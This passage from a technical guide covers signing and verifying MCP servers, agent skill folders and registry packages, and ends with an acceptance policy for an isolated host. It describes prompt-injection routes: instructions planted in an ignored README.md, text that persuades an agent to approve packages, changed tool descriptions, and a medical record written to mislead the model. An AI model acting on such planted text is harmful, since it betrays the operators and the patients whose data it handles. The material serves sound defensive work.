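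| MCPB, a downloadable bundle | The letters "mcp" in the download address | SHA-256 required |

The registry doesn't check the SHA-256 digest for an MCPB bundle, but MCP clients must check it before installing the bundle. This check protects users if somebody replaces the file on the download site. It doesn't protect them from an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account, because the attacker can publish a new entry with the digest of a malicious bundle.

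None of the four ownership proofs includes a signature on the package. The dforge-mcp attacker could have met the npm rule by leaving the name in package.json unchanged. The registry leaves scanning for malicious code to the package sites and to other catalogues that reuse its data. It is still in preview, and its operators warn that they may reset the data, so it isn't a reliable permanent record.

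Entries for remote servers give users even less to check. StackOne's *MCP Registry how to get listed* says that a server listed under a company's domain must run on that domain. The rule makes impersonation harder, but users still can't tell whether the company has changed the server's code.

### Signing a record in the AGNTCY directory

The AGNTCY directory lets programs search for agents by what they can do, for example summarising medical text. Muscariello, Pandey and Polic (2025), in *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service*, describe how it uses Sigstore:

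1. The publisher's program writes a record of the agent's skills and addresses in a standard form and computes its SHA-256 digest, *d*. The digest identifies the record, so any change creates a different record.
2. The program uploads the record to an ordinary container registry.
3. It obtains a short-lived certificate, signs *d* and submits the signature to Sigstore's log, which returns an inclusion proof.
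4. It stores the certificate, signature and log data in a separate object attached to the record. An auditor can later attach another signature without changing the record.
5. A client downloads the record, recomputes *d*, and checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry.

The client can also apply a policy, such as a minimum number of signers or a list of accepted login providers. But signing is optional, and the publisher may be able to publish an unsigned record if the log is unavailable. In the published programming interface, `require_signature` is false by default, so a client that keeps this setting won't reject an impostor's record just because it is unsigned.

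Offline clients need two more precautions. In the verification steps, the client queries the log for an inclusion proof, which the disconnected cluster can't do, so the operators must bring in a bundle that contains the proof. The client also checks whether the certificate has expired, but the steps omit the signed time it needs to check such a short-lived certificate.

A valid signature on a record covers the address of an MCP server but not the code running there. If the record points to a package, operators need to verify that package separately.

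### Signing a skill folder

NVIDIA signs skills with OMS, so SKILL.md gets the same protection as a script. NVIDIA's instructions require rejecting extra files, which is especially important for skills because an agent may read and follow any text file in the folder.

Sigstore's example for models ignores README.md, which is usually harmless because the program that loads the weights doesn't read it. In a skill folder, an attacker could put new instructions in an ignored README.md and the signature would still verify. The operators should therefore not let signatures exclude any text files.

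Skill directories may offer a security score instead. agentskill.sh's *npm-trusted-publishing* gives a skill 97 out of 100 and lists three minor warnings, each for a line that contains the address of npm's own registry. Such a scan may find obviously malicious instructions, but the score doesn't prove who wrote the skill. Users also need the digest of the scanned files to confirm that they have the same copy.

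### A second signature from the registry

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes that registries sign packages, as well as publishers. The proposal addresses *dependency confusion*, in which an attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private package. If the attacker's package has a higher version number, the company's installer may use it instead. A publisher's signature doesn't show which registry supplied a package.

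In McCann's design, the publisher signs a manifest *B* when making the package. The registry checks that signature and the publisher's right to use the name, then signs a statement *A*:

*p* = Sign(publisher's key, *B*)
*r* = Sign(registry's key, *A*), where *A* includes SHA-256(*B*) and the time of acceptance

The user pins the digest of the registry's public key and lists the package names for which that registry is responsible. The installer then rejects packages with those names from anywhere else. It can make up to six checks:

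| Check | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Digest of each file | A changed file |
| Digest of the whole package | A different set of contents |
| Publisher's signature | A manifest the publisher didn't sign |
| Digest of the compressed archive | A change made after packaging |
| Registry's signature and pinned key | A package from another registry |
| Development history, optional | A break in the recorded history |

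McCann timed the checks on an Apple M-series processor. All six took a median of 1.13 milliseconds for a small package, with the development history stored on the same machine. Making, signing, countersigning and verifying the package took 4.51 milliseconds. The checks are fast enough to run at every installation, but McCann didn't test them against attacks.

The security claim rests on a proof that an attack has zero chance of success, assuming nobody can steal the registry's key. The proof has a gap because the threat model lets the attacker alter the user's configuration, which contains the pinned digest by default. An attacker could replace the digest with that of their own registry's key without stealing anything. McCann recommends storing the digest in a separate protected file, but the proof needs this to be a requirement.

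McCann also acknowledges that the design cannot revoke a publisher's stolen key, that a user who receives a false registry key at the start will trust it from then on, and that there is no transparency log yet. McCann suggests adding a log when the public registry has more than 1,000 packages. Until then, a thief could sign a package for one victim without leaving a public record.

The disconnected cluster can get the main benefit of the new format without adopting it, by requiring the gateway staff's internal signature as well as the developer's. A package that bypassed the gateway will then fail verification.

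### An acceptance policy for a disconnected host

Suppose the developer supplies an MCP server that lets the cluster's agent search medical records. The signed manifest, with invented digests, covers everything that the agent or the server will load:

```
records-tools 1.4.0
server.js           sha256   77ad...10c3
SKILL.md            sha256   c02e...9b41
tools.json          sha256   4f98...e6d7
permissions.json    sha256   a1d5...3388
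dependencies.tar    sha256   0be9...72fc
```

After reading the instructions and testing the server, the operators write a local policy:

```
package       records-tools 1.4.0
manifest      sha256 6d21...f80a
publisher     key sha256 b81f...04ce
log-proof     required, 2 of 3 witnesses
files         read /data/records
network       none
deny-list     number 43 or later, not expired
```

The operators sign the policy with a key that neither the agent nor the gateway can use. Otherwise a malicious instruction could persuade the agent to approve another package. The host applies the policy as follows:

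1. It verifies the operators' signature on the policy, then the developer's signature and the log proof for the manifest.
2. It compares the manifest's digest and version with the policy, hashes every file, and refuses the package if any file is missing or extra.
3. It checks the package, its files and the publisher's key against the deny list.
4. It compares permissions.json with the policy and refuses a package that requests more access.
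5. It starts the server under a separate account that can read only /data/records and has no network access.
6. It asks the running server for its list of tools and compares the reply with tools.json before the model sees it.

The fourth step only compares two lists. The operating system has to enforce the limits in the fifth step, because malicious code can ignore its own declaration. The sixth step is needed because a program can generate a different tool description when it runs. The host should repeat the sixth step whenever the server announces a change to its tools.

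If the server runs on another machine in the isolated network, the operators must verify the package on that machine, because a pinned connection key authenticates the machine but not the code it is running.

| Requirement | Key | Log | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions come from a permitted publisher | Yes | No | A trusted copy of the public key |
| The publisher can discover signatures made by a thief | No | Yes | Somebody to read the log |
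| The version is the one the operators approved | To protect the policy | No | A local record of the version and digest |
| The package has only the permissions it declared | To protect the declaration | No | Enforcement by the operating system |
| The host refuses packages known to be bad | To protect the deny list | No, though a search can find entries for it | Regular deliveries of the list |
| The instructions are safe to follow | No | No | Reading and testing |
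| Text returned by a tool is safe to follow | No | No | Limits on what the agent can do |

The last row applies even if every file is genuine. A medical record could contain a sentence written to mislead the model, and the server would return it correctly. Giving the server read-only access doesn't stop the agent from acting on that sentence with another tool, so the operators also need to limit the agent's other tools.
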